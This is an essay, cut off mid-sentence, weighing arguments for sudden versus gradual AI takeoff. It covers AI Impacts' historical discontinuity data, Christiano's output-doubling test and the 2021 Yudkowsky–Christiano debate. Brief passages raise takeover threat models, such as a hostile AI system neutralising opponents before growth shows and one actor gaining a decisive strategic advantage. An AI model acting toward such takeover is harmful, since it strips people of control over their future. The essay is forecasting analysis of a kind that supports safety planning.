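# Sudden AI takeoff as the central forecast or a tail risk: how much weight the Yudkowsky and Bostrom arguments deserve

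## What a discontinuity in AI progress is and how it would be measured

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having limited influence on the world to far exceeding human ability. Writers disagree about whether and when it will happen, and about whether it would happen in one leap, over a few years, or over decades. The best-known early argument for a very fast takeoff is in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated 1965 by later writers). Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an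 "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Two writers turned Good's paragraph into detailed arguments before large neural networks came to dominate the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended a very fast takeoff in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The debate, which the two later collected in a book, made "foom" the informal word for AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2013 technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which starts from Good's paragraph. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the idea to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

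A forecaster can treat a sudden takeoff as her mainline scenario or as a tail risk. Her mainline is the scenario she thinks most likely and builds her default plans around. A tail risk is a less likely scenario that she guards against because of its consequences, as a family insures its house against fire without expecting one. The difference matters in practice. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a slower takeoff as leaving time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, and a sudden one as arriving with little warning.

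### How developers build current AI systems

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers usually train a network in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network receives an enormous body of text, often with images and computer code, and predicts each next fragment. An algorithm then calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. Any ability the network has in grammar or chemistry comes from many rounds of this adjustment, not from rules that people wrote into it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that has to pass tests, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempt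 that scored well more likely.

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from scaling, which means training larger networks on more data with more computation ("compute"). Better algorithms add to this progress by reaching the same performance with less compute. Researchers have found that average prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises, a regularity known as a scaling law. The smooth curve does not settle how abrupt progress will be, because it describes an average over a great deal of text, and a particular skill may improve on a quite different schedule. Each new model also appears only after months of training, so a graph of AI progress is a row of separate dots. Since every release is a small step up, the relevant case for a discontinuity is a dot far above the line through the earlier ones.

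### A jump, a fast continuous takeoff and gradual progress

A discontinuity, or jump, is an advance that puts some measure of progress far above its past trend. The intermediate levels of ability are either skipped or last too briefly for anyone to study or use them. In a fast continuous takeoff, progress speeds up greatly but still passes through every intermediate level. Under gradual progress, AI keeps improving at roughly its usual pace, and people have decades to adjust.

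Speed and continuity are therefore separate properties. The textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, stresses that a takeoff can be very fast and still have no break in it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous, since each point is close in height to the points a millimetre away. The post reviews a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a further year. Progress on that schedule would be continuous but would leave society very little time to absorb the change.

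An intermediate case is an abrupt change in the rate of progress without a jump in the level of ability, which would appear on a graph as a corner instead of a step. This would surprise anyone who had extrapolated the old rate, but it counts as fast continuous takeoff as defined here because no level of ability is skipped.

The speed of takeoff also affects how developers can fix safety problems. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Today, developers find a jailbreak and fix it in the next version. They can keep doing this if takeoff is slow, but if it is fast, they might have to solve the whole class of problem before deployment, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready.

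### Sudden emergence and explosive aftermath

The phrase "hard takeoff" has often covered two claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability across intellectual work. *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates them into sudden emergence and explosive aftermath. Sudden emergence is the claim that AGI arrives abruptly, without predecessors that were nearly as capable. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) discusses this picture as "brain in a box". Explosive aftermath is the claim that progress becomes explosive once AGI exists. Issawiki describes the first as a discontinuity to AGI (*Sudden emergence*) and the second as a discontinuity from AGI (*Explosive aftermath*).

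Advanced AI could emerge suddenly without explosive progress afterwards. Suppose a laboratory finds one missing algorithm, and its best system goes overnight from clumsy assistance to the level of a competent scientist. Suppose also that a single copy fills a data centre and every attempt to improve it needs a year-long training run. The following decade might then bring only modest gains. The human case makes this somewhat plausible. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out in its survey of the arguments, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, that humans reached human-level intelligence and did not go straight on to something far superior. It adds that people usually explain this by the limits of biological hardware, which computers may not share.

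The pace of AI research could also jump without the discovery of a missing algorithm. Suppose that AI systems take over a tenth of the work of AI research, then a third some years later, then two thirds, with every gain on trend. As long as people still do some steps, those steps limit the overall pace, and automating the last of them may multiply it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* makes a modern version of this argument: once AI can fully automate AI research and development, progress in software alone could plausibly keep accelerating even if the stock of hardware stayed fixed. That argument does not depend on how abruptly full automation arrives.

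Good's argument has the same form. It starts from the premise that an ultraintelligent machine already exists and concludes something about what happens afterwards. Even if it is wholly convincing, it is a reason to expect explosive progress after such a machine exists, but not, by itself, a reason to expect the machine to emerge suddenly. AI Impacts grants that the feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it could look much like one to the people living through it.

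### Measuring a jump in years of past progress

AI Impacts measures the size of a discontinuity by the number of years of progress at the previous rate that would have produced the same improvement. In its computer chess example, the record on the Swedish computer chess association's rating list jumped above its trend in 2007 by a little over five years of progress. If the top rating had been rising by 40 points a year (an invented figure) and a new program entered the list 200 points above the trend, the discontinuity would be 200 divided by 40, or five years.

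Dividing a jump by the past rate of progress gives its size in years, so jumps in chess ratings can be compared with jumps in, say, the speed of ships. On this scale, jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare for technologies in general. According to AI Impacts, large discontinuities matter for strategy because two outcomes that have shaped much thinking about AI risk arguably require one. In the first, one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to let it dominate the world. In the second, a single deployment matters more than all others. If large discontinuities are unlikely, plans built around these outcomes matter much less.

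The weak point of this method is that the analyst must choose how to extrapolate the past trend. AI Impacts says it uses judgment to do this, and that judgment can decide the result. Suppose a measure stood at 10, 20, 40 and 80 in successive years and now reaches 160. An analyst who assumes annual doubling expected 160 and finds no discontinuity. Another, who extends a straight line at the average past gain of about 23 points a year, expected 103 and finds an excess worth some 2.4 years of progress. A fast continuous takeoff may also never register as a discontinuity, because a curve that steepens a little each year stays close to its own recent trend. An analyst who finds no discontinuity can therefore rule out a jump but learns little about the speed of progress.

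### Measuring takeoff by its duration

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter of his book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

Planners can use these durations to judge which responses are feasible, since no legislature can act within days. As a measure, they have two drawbacks. First, the start is hard to date. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so observers may never agree on when AI became "human-level", and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. Second, Bostrom's measure covers only the period after AI reaches human level. A world in which AGI appears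 suddenly and one in which it follows ten years of upheaval from slightly weaker systems get the same label if that period lasts equally long in both. Davidson's measure, which starts at 20% of jobs, includes part of the earlier period.

### Measuring takeoff by world output

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world economic output. Takeoff counts as slow if output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be fast, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never reached. At the recent rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. The test distinguishes a world that AI has already transformed when the most powerful systems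 arrive from one that still looks ordinary at that point.

Two invented growth paths show how it works. Both start with an output of 100 and reach 110% growth in year 8.

| Year | Path A: growth | Path A: output | Path A: multiple of output four years earlier | Path B: growth | Path B: output | Path B: multiple of output four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | – | 100 | – |
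| 1 | 5% | 105 | – | 3% | 103 | – |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | – | 3% | 106 | – |
| 3 | 15% | 133 | – | 3% | 109 | – |
| 4 | 20% | 159 | 1.59 | 4% | 114 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 25% | 199 | 1.90 | 6% | 120 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 35% | 269 | 2.33 | 12% | 135 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 60% | 430 | 3.24 | 30% | 175 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 110% | 904 | 5.67 | 110% | 368 | 3.24 |

Path A passes because output more than doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, before the first one-year doubling in year 8. Path B fails because output grows by only 61% in the four years before its one-year doubling begins, at the end of year 7. Output on Path B does more than double over the four years to the end of year 8, but that interval includes the one-year doubling. If the four-year interval did not have to be complete by the time the one-year doubling began, every growing economy would pass.

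Growth in Path B climbs from 4% to 6%, 12%, 30% and 110% without a jump. Christiano has since worked through a simple model with the same result. Total output is the sum of what humans and AI produce, and human output is nearly constant. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output. The total has roughly doubled over the four years before that, so this economy is right on the boundary between passing and failing the test. If AI output instead quadruples every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as humans do, and the total has grown by only about a half over the preceding four years. Steady quadrupling therefore fails the test without any jump. A forecaster who expects the test to fail may expect a leap by one laboratory or only a steep exponential, so her forecast alone doesn't show which side she is on.

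The test is demanding by historical standards. Kokotajlo searched estimates of gross world product over the past twelve thousand years for periods in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC with no earlier doubling in as few as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, though records from that period are sparse. The Industrial Revolution did not meet the test, so it counts as a slow takeoff by this standard.

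The economy could pass Christiano's test and still end up growing extraordinarily fast. At the start of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom cites Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another transition of similar size would bring a doubling about every two weeks. That figure describes growth after the transition, while Christiano's test covers only whether the economy goes through a four-year doubling on the way there.

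Kokotajlo also objects to using output as the yardstick at all. He argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to steer the outcome, is what matters for risk. AI capabilities would cause both this and faster economic growth, but the capabilities involved and the delays might differ. Companies might need years to spread a new technology widely enough to raise world output, while a hostile AI system would need only to neutralise its opponents, which could take much less time. He offers the European conquests as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output stayed on its old trend and growth did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. He warns against leaning heavily on the analogy, and by his account Christiano was not persuaded. Christiano expects AI products to have development cycles so short that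 firms could deploy them and speed up growth in the months or years before much better versions exist.

The objection shows that output can be a late and noisy signal, and that a planner who waits for a four-year doubling as her warning may wait too long, though it does not show that control would be lost first. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* allows for this by distinguishing takeoff in capabilities from takeoff in impacts, which need not coincide. Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return, e.g. whether there have been warning incidents, how many rival projects exist, and how aware of the risk the relevant people are. He admits that this gives up precise criteria. His list is closer than Christiano's test to what people would be worried about, though the test is easier to bet on.

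### When the choice of measure creates the jump

Some discontinuities result entirely from how something is counted. The clearest case is a count that starts at zero. AI Impacts gives the example of a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number in the world went from zero to one, and because there had been no earlier progress, that step equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. Every new product has such a day, and AI Impacts excludes these cases. The number of AGIs is the same kind of count, and it will go from zero to one at some moment however smoothly the underlying abilities have grown.

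A more serious version of the idea is that a new technology might start high on a measure people care about. The first aeroplane, for example, was 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build insect-sized ones first. AI Impacts replies that if the new quality were important, some broader and older measure would jump too. An AI system whose novel trait revolutionised the economy would also produce a sudden gain in the ability to turn resources into profit. A reported jump on a new measure can therefore be checked against the older measures that should have moved with it.

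Pass-or-fail scores produce a less obvious illusion, in which steady progress looks like a jump. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake means failure, and a series of AI models halves its error rate per step every year, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. The chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the 50th power, which gives about 0.001%, 0.5%, 8%, 28% and 53%. When the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the score rises by about seven percentage points, after rising by half a point the year before. At the previous year's pace, that gain would have taken about fourteen years, even though the error rate halved in both years.

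The pass rate can still be the right thing to graph. If a task matters only when complete, such as carrying out a research project unaided, people will feel the effect of the 53%, and smooth progress per step will be little help to anyone who was watching the score. Astral Codex Ten raises a related problem for those who expect smoothness, which is that progress may look gradual only to someone who already knows which measure to graph. After the event, an analyst can nearly always find one measure that rose steadily and another that jumped. The best evidence therefore comes from measures that developers were already working hard to improve, and that somebody chose, along with a rule for extrapolating them, before the results came in.

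## How often technologies jump, and why gradual progress is the usual starting assumption

A forecaster can estimate how likely AI is to jump before considering anything specific to AI. She picks a group of comparable technologies, called a reference class, and counts what fraction of them jumped. That fraction, called the base rate, is her starting probability for AI, which she can then raise or lower using evidence about AI itself. The hard part is choosing the reference class, because a few dozen carefully measured records and a long list of whole fields yield different base rates.

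### AI Impacts' search for historical jumps

The most detailed count comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020. Its researchers deliberately looked for jumps, drawing candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and the public. Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. For each candidate, they chose one or more measures with usable historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and compared each new record with an extrapolation of the earlier ones. They measured the size of a jump as the years of progress it represented at the past rate, minus the years since the previous record. For example, a gain equal to 100 years of past progress that arrived five years after the previous record counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

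The researchers classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and bigger ones as large. They called a jump robust if they judged that the new record lay clearly outside every plausible continuation of the trend. Many jumps failed this test. For instance, estimates of book production in western Europe are noisy and come at intervals of fifty or a hundred years, so a point can easily land a century ahead of the best-fitting curve.

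The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one equal to more than a hundred. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a jump that was both large and robust, and ten events produced all of these jumps. On average, a trend had a large, robust jump about once per thousand years of data.

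The 32% figure is too high for an ordinary technology, because the researchers picked trends they already suspected of jumping. AI Impacts treats it as a loose upper bound. However, Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the work left her thinking large jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the team kept finding them where it had not been looking.

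How often a trend jumped depended heavily on what it measured. A "feature" here is a desirable quality that is not the main purpose of the activity, such as the size of a ship, while a performance measure comes close to measuring that purpose.

| Kind of measure | Trends studied | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 3 |
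| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 20 | 15 |

The steamship *Great Eastern* shows how one feature can jump without much else changing. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made it about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of the trend. The researchers used Royal Navy warships as a stand-in because they had no long record for ships in general. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years, and it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. One determined builder can push size far beyond what customers want, but it is much harder to do this with overall usefulness because many rivals are already competing on it.

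AI developers compete mainly on performance, so the row with no large jumps is arguably the closest match to AI, but it covers only six trends. If 30% of all such trends had a large jump, a sample of six would contain none about 12% of the time. Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years, though each covers only one narrow ability.

### Nuclear weapons and the first non-stop Atlantic flight

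Nuclear weapons produced the best-known jump in the collection. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of it. By Grace's account, explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, rated around 4,500. The earlier rise was two doublings, or about one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about eleven more, which would have taken some 5,600 years at that pace. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace.

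Grace lists several features that might explain the size of the jump. Nuclear fission was a newly discovered energy source that releases far more energy per unit of mass than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so a weapon below that threshold does not work. By the time physicists understood that such a weapon was possible, it was already worth an enormous effort to build, and the United States spent the equivalent of about $23 billion in 2018 money on the Manhattan Project. Even so, AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost is weak.

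Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic, and they had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years. That year John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across, in a converted bomber. It took about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean.

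Aeroplanes themselves did not suddenly improve in 1919. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of a record-holding liner in 1909. If it could have flown the whole crossing, it would have reached that speed only about six years before the ships did. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next sixteen years, but this did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, and the record then reflected all of the gains in speed at once.

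A well-informed observer can sometimes see such a jump coming. The first intercontinental missile, tested in 1957, was another example. A missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must travel at around 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane then flew. Anyone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that the crossing record would leap as soon as a rocket had the range. Steady progress on the underlying abilities could likewise give some warning of a sudden change in what AI systems can do for the economy.

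Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes of pace. Grace counts 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change came with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. She describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. A jump to AGI and explosive progress after AGI are separate claims, but if the pattern holds, seeing the jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

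### Fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list

In 2021 Yudkowsky, Christiano and several colleagues debated AI forecasting online, and 5% came up repeatedly as a base rate for a big discontinuity. A forecaster who read the published transcript replied that the true figure was much higher. The forecaster had taken 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, ranging from aviation to roller coasters, read briefly about each, and judged whether it had ever jumped. Nineteen had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the actual or possible jumps seemed big, which gives a base rate of 24%. If a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which is a guess, the rate falls to 8%.

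Wikipedia's editors were not thinking about jumps when they drew up their list, so it is a fairer sample than one assembled by offering rewards for examples of jumps. But the forecaster had no measurements for most of the fields and relied on personal judgment, and admitted that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them. AI Impacts studied eight of the same fields and found a large, robust discontinuity in three. At that rate, four or five of the twelve big jumps would hold up under closer study, which is near the forecaster's guess.

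The counts also use different units. AI Impacts counted single measures, while the Wikipedia list consists of whole fields, and a field as broad as robotics contains many measures that might jump. Which unit suits AI is debatable. A sudden improvement in doing research would matter a great deal to takeoff, but AI could also jump in an area that matters little to it, such as diagnosing cancer.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had used the 5% figure in the debate, accepted 24% as a reasonable chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history. His 5% was for the narrower question of whether the jump would come at the point where AI reaches roughly human level. He also went low because people had been working on AI for about sixty years and had probably found many of the easy discoveries, because nobody could point to anything that seemed likely to cause a jump, and because the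 jump under discussion was far bigger than most of the twelve.

Shah also doubted some of the individual cases. Petroleum use rose abruptly after 1850, but that happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one. The relevant question is whether people suddenly became much better at, say, heating their homes. Another participant questioned the transistor. The type that made modern chips possible dates from 1959, but data compiled by the economist William Nordhaus show that the computation a dollar could buy kept growing at practically the same rate around that date, so a revolutionary component does not always bring a jump in what people wanted it for.

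### Why a slightly worse version usually comes first

A base rate is more trustworthy if there is a reason for it, and Christiano (2018) gives one in *Takeoff speeds*. For most things people want to build, it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version first. If many people are trying and the worse version is nearly as valuable, somebody will build it before anyone builds the better one. The better version then replaces something almost as good.

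Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine would earn its maker $10 billion a year, and that a version with a few defects would earn $9 billion a year and could be built a year earlier. No company able to build the defective version would wait for the better one, because a competitor would take the $9 billion. The better machine would then add only $1 billion a year when it arrived. If the defective version would earn nothing, nobody would sell it, and the full $10 billion a year would arrive at once. The argument for gradual progress therefore requires that the worse version be easier to build and nearly as valuable, and that enough people be looking for it.

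AI Impacts found no jump in American deaths from syphilis due to penicillin, though many people would expect one. Grace explains that penicillin seems to have been not much more effective than the previous drug, though much less unpleasant to take. The previous drug was a great improvement on mercury, which had been a usual treatment until shortly before. AI Impacts makes a similar point about software that anyone can copy almost for free. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse one.

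Christiano's argument implies that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly less intelligent one. That earlier system would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the later one would bring. The most powerful systems would then arrive in a world that their predecessors had already changed, which his output-doubling test is meant to detect.

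This argument supports continuous progress but puts no limit on its speed. The slightly worse version has to come first, but it may come only a month earlier, so planners' warning time is only as long as the gap between versions.

### Where the argument fails

If few people are trying to improve a technology, nobody may build the intermediate versions. Shah suggested that this partly explains the jump to the printing press. He roughly estimated that Europe was producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year when printing arrived, with some 25,000 person-years of labour. Presumably only a tiny part of that effort went into finding better methods, so a newcomer with a good idea could overtake everyone else.

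However, it is easy to claim after the event that a field was neglected. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a small group built AGI with an obscure method, a defender of gradual progress could say that the method had been a neglected field, and the theory would then rule out nothing. Christiano responded by looking at the task instead of the method. He would be surprised if a neglected technology suddenly overtook the best existing way of doing something that people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He thinks this happens but accounts for a minority of progress.

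The argument also fails for all-or-nothing technologies, where a slightly worse version is close to worthless. An aeroplane that can fly only nine tenths of the way across the Atlantic is no use for crossing it. Christiano has called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument's otherwise good historical record. The question for AI is whether general intelligence has a similar threshold, so that a system just below it is of little use.

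A secret insight can have the same effect as neglect, even in a crowded field. The debaters borrowed this idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses "secret" for an important truth that hardly anyone has discovered yet. If the last step to AGI is a single idea and one laboratory finds it, its rivals cannot supply a slightly worse version because they do not know what to build. Christiano replied that valuable inventions generally take a great deal of work besides the idea. The more people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of further work.

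A sudden rise in spending could also cause a jump, as the Manhattan Project did. In AI, the rise would have to be enormous to count as a discontinuity. Around the time of GPT-3 (2020), one participant in the discussion of the Wikipedia count estimated that an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about a trillion dollars, roughly ten thousand times the $100 million or so spent on the leading AI projects. But the computation behind leading systems had been growing so quickly that a ten-thousandfold increase equalled slightly under four years of progress, well short of even a moderate discontinuity.

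### The Wright brothers, nuclear weapons and start-ups in the 2021 debate

Yudkowsky and Christiano debated these points in September 2021. Yudkowsky's precedents included the Chicago pile, the first nuclear reactor, and the Wright brothers' prototypes. A pile of uranium and graphite slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction is almost identical to one just large enough, but its reaction dies away. The Wrights' 1900 glider had only about half the lift they had expected, and their 1901 glider did even worse. They then tested some 200 wing designs in a wind tunnel, and in 1902 they flew an improved glider hundreds of times. Slightly worse versions did come first, but none was nearly as valuable as a working aeroplane would become. These precedents count against Christiano's premise that the slightly worse version is nearly as valuable, but not against his premise that it is easier to build.

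Christiano thought the Wright brothers were a poor guide to AI because aviation was then a tiny field. Their first aeroplane was worth very little, so hardly anyone was competing to build one and two brothers could take the lead. Larger rewards generally attract more people, and he expected transformative AI to come from a giant industry. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, summarised Yudkowsky's view as being that a future AI system can simply start being generally intelligent, just as the Wright Flyer simply started flying. He took Christiano to believe that AI has already had its Wright Flyer in AlexNet, a neural network that made important progress in image recognition in 2012, and that the field is now in the long slog from first flight to profitable airlines.

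The dispute about nuclear weapons was over whether base rates help predict the effects of a new kind of technology. Rob Bensinger, another colleague of Yudkowsky's, imagined someone in 1800 who learns from a visiting alien that unknown physics will one day allow bombs able to destroy a city, and who wonders whether the first such bomb will also destroy the Earth. Bensinger thought the history of ships and buildings would be almost no help, since the answer depended entirely on the physics. By the same reasoning, the effect of the first AGI will depend on how it works, however modest the effects of the first telescope or steam engine were.

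Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" would be a reason to move away from the base rate, but he would still start from about 5% and adjust as he learned how the bomb worked. He saw nothing comparable to new physics in AI. As far as he could tell, a human brain was not different in kind from an artificial neural network, and human level was no more a natural boundary for AI than ten metres is for the length of a bridge. Bensinger answered that he was relying on a known case, because humans had already taken over the world through general intelligence. His answer rests on the argument from human evolution, which Yudkowsky also relies on and which needs its own examination.

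I think Shah's procedure is better, even for someone who shares Bensinger's suspicion that AGI is special. A forecaster who starts with a low probability can still change her mind, but she has to say which fact about AI changed it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, compared sudden AGI to the ambitions of start-ups. Many founders have a plausible account of how their company will revolutionise an industry, and whether they are right depends, as with sudden AGI, on facts about the physical world that outsiders do not know. If that ignorance is enough to give sudden AGI a probability above 5%, he could not see how to avoid giving countless start-ups more than 5% as well. He pointed to Peter Thiel, a highly successful investor who had backed many companies with ambitious plans for physical technology. Karnofsky did not think any of them had come close to its original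 vision, though some had made money by doing something far less exciting.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from company founders. He said that Steve Jobs had been unable to find a successor at Apple who was 90% as good as himself, despite being able to offer almost unlimited money. There are billions of people, all built to nearly the same design, and there will be far fewer AI projects. Yudkowsky argued that if even the best human has no close rival, there is no reason to expect the best AI project to have one. His account of Jobs's search was second-hand, and Richard Ngo, another participant, questioned its relevance. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the gradualist side, replied that ordinary data on incomes, market shares and innovation already suggest that the leader in a new technology is typically months to a few years ahead of its followers. A lead of that size could matter a great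 deal if AI were improving very quickly, but it is much smaller than a jump equal to a century of progress.

### Trends whose causes change

Yudkowsky's more general objection to reasoning from past trends comes from the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a statistical pattern observed under one policy may break down when the policy changes. For years, for example, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government deliberately raised inflation to reduce unemployment, firms and workers would come to expect higher prices and adjust their behaviour, and the pattern would disappear. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. It implies that forecasters must understand what caused a pattern to predict what will happen under new conditions.

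On this reasoning, the historical record of technology has a weakness as evidence about AI. In every trend that AI Impacts studied, humans did the inventing, and their brains hardly changed over the whole period. If AI takes over the inventing, one cause of all these trends changes, and jumps may not be as rare or as common as they were under human inventors. Even the forecaster behind the Wikipedia count noted that the estimates might apply only while humans do the research.

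Christiano replied in 2021 that everyone relies on past trends nearly all the time. Batteries, solar panels and computers improve at an unsurprising rate in most years. Because this doesn't astonish Yudkowsky every year, Christiano argued, he must be making much the same forecasts for them as everyone else. To argue that AGI will break from past trends, Yudkowsky therefore has to identify something about it that does not apply equally to every other technology, or to AI so far. Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists made exceptions too, because they applied their rule to AI projects but not to people like Steve Jobs.

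A gradualist can add that AI may take over the research by degrees, in which case the old trend will also become unreliable by degrees. Christiano's explanation of why jumps are rare is also a claim about causes, which is what Lucas asked for. It depends on many competitors looking for profitable improvements, and those competitors need not be human. It would fail if AI research moved so fast that one project could go through many generations of systems before its rivals released anything, or if the project kept its systems to itself.

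The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat past growth rates as a ceiling on future ones, because the speed of the researchers is what would change. It is a much weaker argument for a jump, so it should make a forecaster less sure how fast AI will progress but only slightly more inclined to expect AI to skip levels of ability.

### From a count of jumps to a probability for AI

The Wikipedia count can be turned into a starting probability by finding first the chance that a technology ever has a big jump, and then the chance that the jump comes when human-level AI arrives. Counting only the jumps likely to pass AI Impacts' strict test gives 4 in 50, which rises to 12 in 50 if every jump that looked big to the forecaster is included.

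One way to take the second step is to use the average wait in years. In the Wikipedia count, excluding printing, the average wait for a first big jump was 88 years, measured from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. That is a chance of about 1% a year, or about 18% over twenty years (1 − 0.99^20).

Jumps can also be measured by their share of total progress. In AI Impacts' data, trends with at least one large, robust jump made 38% of their total progress in such jumps. If AI is a technology that has such jumps, and human level is an arbitrary point on the way up, there is a 38% chance that human level falls inside one.

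| | Narrow class | Generous class |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies with a big jump | 4 of 50 (8%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Chance of a jump in a given twenty years (multiply by 18%) | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| Chance that a given level is reached in a jump (multiply by 38%) | 3% | 9% |

The calendar method probably gives too low a figure for AI, because twenty years of AI research may contain as much progress as a century in most fields. Counting by progress avoids this problem, but the 38% it uses comes from trends that researchers selected for their jumps, and applying it to the generous class is questionable. Grace reports that about 14% of progress across all 38 selected trends came in large, robust jumps, which provides a rough ceiling. A starting probability of about 5% seems reasonable to me, and anything from 2% to 10% is defensible.

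Christiano's own figures in 2021 were higher. He put the chance that the world economy would fail his output-doubling test at about 30%, close to the one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff that Astral Codex Ten attributes to him. He put the chance of something like the more abrupt world that Yudkowsky expected at between 10% and 20%. This lower range is closer to an estimate of the chance of a jump, because a steep but unbroken rise can also fail the test. It already takes account of arguments about AI that a base rate leaves out.

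A starting probability of 5% means the odds against a jump are 19 to 1. A jump becomes more likely than not only if the arguments and evidence about AI, taken together, are more than 19 times as probable in a world where a jump is coming as in one where it is not. A forecaster who starts from the generous 9% would need a factor of about ten.

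## Testing Yudkowsky's argument from returns on intelligence

A forecaster who starts with a 5% chance of a jump needs a reason specific to AI to raise it. Yudkowsky's reason is that AI could improve the intelligence that produces improvements. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls the key quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further a mind improves when it uses a gain in thinking ability to improve itself again.

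His argument for a sudden takeoff, put together from the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson and the 2013 report, has five premises:

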